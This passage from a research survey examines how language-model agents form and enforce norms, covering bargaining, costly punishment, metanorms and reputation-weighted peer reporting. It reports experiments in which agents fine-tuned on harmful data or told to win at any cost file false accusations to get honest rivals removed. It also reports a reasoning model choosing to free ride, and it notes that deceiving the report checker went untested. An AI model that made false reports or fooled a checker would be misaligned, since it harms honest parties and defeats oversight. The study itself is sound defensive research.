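How much an agent can lose by being flexible depends on which norms it accepts. A maximiser that accepts equal shares risks getting 2 instead of 4, but if it accepts only impartial norms, a partner cannot use its flexibility to obtain the outcome with payoffs of 1 and 11. A selfish partner can still pick the impartial norm that suits it best and present that choice as a principle.

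### Language models with unfamiliar partners

The largest test of this kind was a 2024 contest for language-model agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results for 25 teams in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The agents faced unfamiliar partners in situations such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike and agreeing on a pub with friends who preferred different ones. In some scenarios the agent was a visitor among players with established habits, and in others copies of it formed the majority.

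The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required following conventions, and also in those that required negotiation or persuasion. But every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model now far behind the best, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Stronger models may still choose only the option they prefer. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round of Bach or Stravinsky, whereas people usually learn to take turns. Prompting it to think about its partner before choosing improved coordination.

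*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) tested a similar game in which the agents had to learn the payoffs as they played. Towards the end, agents that reasoned about their partner's strategy followed a cooperative pattern 78.6% of the time, while the unaided model never did. However, the prompt specified the pattern, so the agents didn't have to decide which arrangement was fair.

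Negotiating models sometimes behave like the equaliser. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. Nearly half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes, because the agents' projects needed different amounts. An equal split is easy to agree on, but agents that choose it may never learn each other's needs.

Agents can reach a deal without resolving their disagreement well. In the simulated markets of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models reached agreement easily, but only about 8% of the deals made by Claude and GPT-5.4 were both efficient and fair. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers, while agents based on Bayesian statistics bargained hard and often refused offers. A model that accepts most offers will rarely miss a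 deal, but a partner that knows this can ask for more.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) comes closest to showing the trade-off directly. In simulations of a game like Bach or Stravinsky, some agents had no reason to change their behaviour when they received no reward. This gave them an advantage against learning agents, which had to adapt.

### Attempts to ease the trade-off

Better learning alone cannot remove the problem. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if some fixed strategy would certainly get the partner to cooperate. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (2024) gives a more hopeful result for a newcomer that can watch a population whose members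 already cooperate well with one another. But the members of such a population have already settled the disagreements that separately trained agents still face.

Being exploitable can lead to cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents against a wide variety of partners, which taught them to adapt during a game. Another agent could then learn to extort them into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. But the game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome. In the concert game, the same pressure might push the agents towards different concerts.

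The clearest progress is theoretical and concerns agents that can read each other's programs. In the model from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), each side submits a program that makes its usual demands. If these demands would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs compare the alternatives each would accept and choose one that both accept. This is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves nobody worse off whatever the original demands were.

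Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent prefers a program that guarantees each side at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the concert game this guarantee is 2 for the maximiser and 1 for the equaliser, which equals the ceiling that Stastny and colleagues derived. The agents could reach it by going to Bach a third of the time, to Stravinsky a third of the time and to different concerts the rest of the time. This is wasteful, but much better than never meeting, and neither agent has to accept the other's norm. The maximiser gains nothing by provoking a disagreement, because its payoff from the fallback is no higher than its payoff from giving in.

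The assumptions are demanding, since both sides must commit at the same time, read each other's programs exactly and expect no punishment for offering a fallback. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni acknowledges that the published procedure needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. DiGiovanni adds that current models mostly reason poorly about such arrangements, even when given a lot of explanation.

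Agents may also commit too early to be able to use a fallback. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two agents that lock in demands for 50% and 70% of the same resource. Once neither can back down, the number of norms each would have accepted no longer matters.

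## Free riders, costly punishment and false accusations

Agents that agree on a norm still have to enforce it. Punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off, so agents may follow the norm but leave enforcement to others, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem.

In the earlier public-goods game, each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each of four players. If every player starts with 20 tokens, one who keeps everything gains 12 compared with contributing it all, and leaves each of the others 8 worse off. Any player can pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else, so paying 4 cancels the free rider's gain. If the free rider then contributes fully in the next round, the punisher recovers 8 tokens and comes out 4 ahead, while the two players who didn't punish each come out 8 ahead. If the players change groups after every round, the punisher still pays 4 tokens, but the benefit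 goes to the free rider's next group.

In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), a punisher contributes to the pot and also gives up γ to impose a larger fine, β, on each defector. In a group with m defectors, the punisher earns mγ less than a member who contributes but never punishes. Once no one defects, the two earn the same. The number of punishers can then fall by chance until there are too few to deter defection.

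### Axelrod's metanorm

In 1986 Axelrod tested his remedy, the metanorm of also punishing those who let violations pass, in a simulation with 20 agents. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) later rebuilt the simulation in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. An agent that defects gains 3 and lowers everyone else's payoff by 1. Punishing a defector lowers the punisher's payoff by 2 and the defector's by 9. The same two amounts apply when an agent punishes another for failing to punish.

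Each chance to defect comes with a known probability, S, that any particular agent will notice. An agent defects if its boldness is greater than S. Its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has noticed. After every four rounds, the more successful agents leave more copies, with occasional random changes.

Without the metanorm, vengeful agents lose 2 points each time they punish, so vengefulness dies out and boldness spreads. The metanorm makes leniency risky. Suppose S is 0.5 and all the others are fully vengeful. An agent that notices a defection and does nothing saves 2 points, but each of the 18 other bystanders has a 50% chance of noticing and taking 9 points from it, so its expected loss is 81 points.

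Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm held every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The norm's success undermined it, because when everyone is vengeful, agents defect only if S is tiny. At an S of 0.01, an agent that does not punish a defection expects to lose 18 × 0.01 × 9, or about 1.6 points, which is less than the 2 points it saves by not punishing. Lenient agents then start to do better than vengeful ones, so vengefulness falls and boldness returns. However, the norm held in almost all runs when Galan and Izquierdo raised the payoff for defecting from 3 to 10. Agents then defected in riskier situations, where others were more likely to notice anyone who failed to punish.

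The original result also depended on extreme penalties. In one round, an agent could gain 3 points by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both metanorm payoffs to a tenth of their original size, the norm collapsed quickly. They consider the smaller payoffs more realistic, since people may grumble at someone who arrives late but rarely at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness.

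The metanorm raises the question of who punishes those who ignore it. Axelrod avoided this question by giving each agent a single level of vengefulness, which governed its punishment of both violators and non-punishers. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* reports that the willingness to punish non-punishers dies out unless it is linked to the willingness to punish violators. *The evolution of metanorms*, another replication, generally supported Axelrod's results and did not find the link necessary. Since small changes to the model can reverse its results, neither finding establishes what would happen in a real group.

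Reputation is a less burdensome way to enforce a metanorm. Warnakulasuriya et al. (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, contrast punishment with indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. An agent that refuses to help a member with a bad reputation saves effort, so it loses nothing directly by punishing. But observers have to tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. Stern Judging does this, while Image Score lowers the refuser's reputation in both cases.

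### Metanorms in conversation

In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024), seven GPT-4 agents played a version of Axelrod's game. Each agent could take a test, worth 50 points on average, or cheat and get about 30 more. The agents then saw and discussed all the scores, and each could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. Cheating therefore lowered an agent's expected score if its chance of being punished was above one in three.

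Punishment was rare unless the instructions made agents both bold and vengeful. Even then, some groups had no punishment, apparently because every agent was avoiding retaliation. In two other groups, a cheat punished an honest agent that had attacked another cheat. Horiguchi and colleagues conclude that metanorms emerged, but the cases they describe are nearly the reverse of Axelrod's, because agents were punished for enforcing the norm rather than for failing to enforce it.

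When Horiguchi and colleagues let successful personalities spread, boldness and vengefulness fluctuated around moderate values. In a variant that described personalities in free text, cheating stayed common in one of five trials and soon died out in two others, so agents with the same options can end up with opposite norms.

### Early tests of costly punishment

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied whether populations of language models learn to cooperate over generations. Twelve agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair, the donor, could give up some of its resources so that the other received twice that amount. The donor saw how the recipient had recently treated others. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

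Over ten generations, populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer on average, while those running on GPT-4o became slightly poorer. Vallinder and Hughes then let donors give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of a recipient's. This raised the final resources of the Claude populations, sharply lowered those of populations running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and changed those of the GPT-4o populations little.

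The Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters. The Claude agents punished in 0.06%, or roughly four times in some 7,200 encounters, so the punishments can hardly have improved the Claude populations. The threat of punishment may have been enough. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since there were only five runs and results varied widely. Without the option to punish, two of the five Claude populations never developed much cooperation, perhaps because their first generation gave slightly less.

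Vallinder and Hughes also could not rule out that newly created Claude agents tend to write more generous strategies regardless of which agents survive. For this reason, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a comparison without selection.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a choice about enforcement. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents running on the same model chose between a group with sanctions and one without. They then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to their group's pot. An agent that contributed c in a group of N received

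(20 − c) + 1.6 · (total contributions)/N

Agents had a further 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend on one another, with each token buying either a reward of 1 or a punishment of 3. In a group of seven, an agent that contributes nothing gains about 15.4 tokens, but it loses 18 if the other six each spend one token on punishing it. Each of the six would still be better off keeping its token and leaving the punishment to the others.

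The last column of the table is an estimate based on average contributions and payoffs. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but each token spent on punishment destroys four in total.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Tokens lost to punishment, per agent and round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 4.4 |
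| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 3.4 |

The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, all contributed less than the four conventional ones. o1-mini wrote in its reasoning that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But it isn't clear that reasoning caused the lower contributions, because o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, although its high-effort version was run only once, as was o1-preview. The high-effort o3-mini also lost so many tokens to punishment that its agents averaged 37 per round, less than the 40 they would have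 earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

People in the human experiment that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues copied contributed 18.3 tokens on average and gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, but every model used rewards more often than punishments. Agents that reward one another lose nothing overall, but unlike agents that punish, they have to keep spending tokens even when everyone complies. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest ones would behave.

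### When the option to punish makes things worse

Results from 2026 are mostly discouraging for costly punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared groups with and without a punishment stage in the four-player game from the start of this section. In the human experiments, punishment raised the average final-round contribution from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. With six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5, it lowered the average by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

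In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Some people also punish high contributors, typically free riders taking revenge on whoever punished them. Revenge doesn't explain the models' behaviour, because agents that had just received punishment were not noticeably more likely to give it. In two of the three sizes, the pattern was already present in the first round, before any agent had been punished. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, targeted low contributors, but its contributions still didn't rise.

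Replacing the word "punishment" with "deduction", "fee" or "points" did not consistently change contributions. Teo warns that the targeting pattern varied a lot between wordings and that the program counted unreadable answers as no punishment, so the models may have punished more than reported.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared punishment with other remedies. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and had to trade for the other two. Any trader could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. The agents could always talk to one another, and seven of the eight markets added one mechanism. Scripted cheats joined after rounds 50, 100 and 150. The scores are the average honest agent's total utility over 200 rounds:

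| Mechanism | First 50 rounds, no cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral mediator carries out the trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| An automatic regulator imposes fines | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Formal complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Agents pay 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

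Ng and Shen say costly punishment came last because self-interested agents left the punishing to others (the second-order problem). That can explain why punishment didn't help, but not why it did harm, since a market where nobody punished should have done about as well as one with communication alone. The market with costly punishment was already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, so agents probably did pay to punish and hurt honest traders. Each market ran only once, though, and a repeat could change the order.

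The complaint mechanism came second to last. An agent lost 1 point for filing a complaint, received 3 if it was the victim and the complaint succeeded, and lost another 2 if the complaint was invalid. A victim gained by complaining only if its chance of success was above 60%. A bystander always lost the filing fee and received no compensation, so agents had no material reason to report a wrong done to someone else. The two best mechanisms, the mediator and partner choice, don't rely on punishment. The mediator makes cheating impossible in the trades it handles and charges no fee, and partner choice lets agents avoid cheats.

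Language models also seem unlikely to give one another the job of punishing. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed rules for their group in 30 runs. They often proposed penalties, but always ones imposed by an overseer or the simulation itself. They never proposed that members give up their own resources to punish each other, although an evolutionary search over possible rules did produce such a rule.

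A group can settle who has to punish by giving the job to one agent. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) describes a game in which a leader sees every contribution and can deduct any amount up to a member's whole balance. But nobody can punish the leader, so the group depends on the leader's honesty.

### Peer reports and false accusations

Many platforms divide the work by letting any member report a violation and having a central authority decide on the penalty. Ye and Steinhardt tested this arrangement in three simulated environments:

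- In social media marketing, agents advertise products and compete for the votes of simulated users.
- In a contest between chatbots, pairs of agents answer the same request and the one that users prefer wins.
- In a fishery, agents share a lake whose fish population can collapse.

The rules came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising standards and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Half the agents were compliant. The others either ran on models fine-tuned on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice, or had instructions to win by any means. Agents could report each other in each of 15 rounds, and an agent the platform removed earned nothing more.

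Competition gives agents a reason to report, because each removal leaves one fewer rival. This eases the second-order problem, but agents have just as much reason to report a rival that has done nothing wrong. Some non-compliant agents filed false reports. When the platform removed everyone who was reported, the fine-tuned agents got compliant agents removed almost as fast as violators in two of the three environments. In the third, the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

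The obvious defence against false reports is to check them. In the *Checked* design, a small language model looks at the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's explanation, and the platform removes the agent only if the model is confident of a violation. This filters out many false reports, but the platform has to check every report, and an agent whose report is rejected can file another in the next round.

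*Backfire* adds a deterrent by removing any agent whose report the checker rejects. It works well against agents that file many false reports, because the checker soon rejects one. But it also removes agents that make an honest mistake or whose accurate report the checker wrongly rejects. This makes reporting risky for honest agents, which may bring back the second-order problem.

### Weighting reports by the reporter's record

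The other two designs give each agent a reputation based on its past reports. In *RepVote*, an agent with v valid reports and f false ones has the reputation

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

The 2 and the 3 act as a starting record, so a new agent's reputation begins at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. When that score reaches 2/3, the platform checks the accused, updates the reputations of everyone who reported it and resets the score to zero. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough to start a check, while a report from an agent with a worse record only leads to one if other agents report the accused too.

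RepVote treats a valid report and a false one as equally informative, so an agent can hide false reports among valid ones. *EscRepVote* makes each false report count for more than the one before:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k · (1 + 2 + … + f))

Ye and Steinhardt set the factor k to 3, so the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. For an agent with as many valid reports as false ones, the two reputations develop like this:

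| Valid reports | False reports | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

With four reports of each kind, an agent's reputation is 6/11, or 0.55, under RepVote and 6/(3 + 4 + 30) = 6/37, or 0.16, under EscRepVote. It takes two reports from agents with a reputation of 0.55 to start a check, and five from agents with a reputation of 0.16. As the number of reports of each kind grows, the reputation levels off at 0.5 under RepVote but keeps falling towards zero under EscRepVote. A fixed weight of 3 for each false report would not bring the reputation towards zero, because it would level off at 0.25.

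Ye and Steinhardt also calculate how many valid reports an agent needs to keep its reputation at 2/3 or above. Under RepVote it needs two for every false report. Under EscRepVote an agent that has filed f false reports needs 3f(f + 1) valid ones, which is 6 for one false report, 18 for two and 90 for five. An agent that files 300 reports can therefore include 100 false ones under RepVote but only nine under EscRepVote.

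The same arithmetic works against honest agents that stay for a long time. An agent that is right nine times out of ten has a reputation of 0.73 after ten reports but only 0.51 after 50, although it is just as reliable. This hardly matters in 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would probably need to let old mistakes expire, which would also let dishonest agents recover their reputations.

### How the defences compared

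Ye and Steinhardt tested the designs in 12 settings, combining the three environments with four kinds of non-compliant agent. They scored each design based on how many violators it removes for a given share of compliant agents removed by mistake. A score of 1 means the design does no better than removing agents at random.

| Design | Best in | First or second in | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
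| Remove everyone reported | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 5 | 6 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 11 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Backfire won most often, and it came first in all three environments when the agents had explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system. In the chatbot contest with fine-tuned agents, however, it did worse than random removal. EscRepVote never reached Backfire's best scores, because it doesn't remove agents for false reports and has to wait for others to report those agents' violations. But it was always clearly better than chance, so it is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents will take part. It also needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 settings.

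Small differences between scores mean little. In social media marketing with agents told only to compete aggressively, the top three designs scored 3.38, 3.26 and 3.25. When Ye and Steinhardt raised k from 1 to 7, EscRepVote's score in one setting went from 4.43 to 3.13, then to 6.61 and then to 3.64. They attribute such jumps to chance, since this test had only four runs per setting. Setting k to 1 was never the best choice, which supports giving false reports extra weight, but the evidence for setting it to exactly 3 is weak.

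Another source of error is the judge, GPT-5 mini, a language model that decided which agents had really broken the rules. Its verdicts on individual agents matched a stronger model's in 81% to 89% of cases. In every environment it was more likely to miss violations than to report ones that hadn't happened, so some of the reports counted as false may have been correct. The checker inside the designs was a much smaller language model, and Ye and Steinhardt didn't test what happens if agents try to deceive it.

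The agents are also simpler than members of a real group, who may break one rule and respect another, or behave well until they fall behind. Each agent is either compliant or not from the start. The mathematical analysis assumes a single agent that mixes true and false reports at a steady rate, so it doesn't cover agents that coordinate their accusations or adjust to their current reputation.

Most importantly for norm learning, every agent reads the norms in its instructions, so none has to work them out. A newcomer that is still learning would sometimes report harmless behaviour in good faith, and EscRepVote would treat those reports like lies. Two early mistakes would lower its reputation from 0.67 to 0.17, and it would need 18 valid reports to recover. It would also have fewer chances to get reports validated, because its reports alone would seldom trigger a check.
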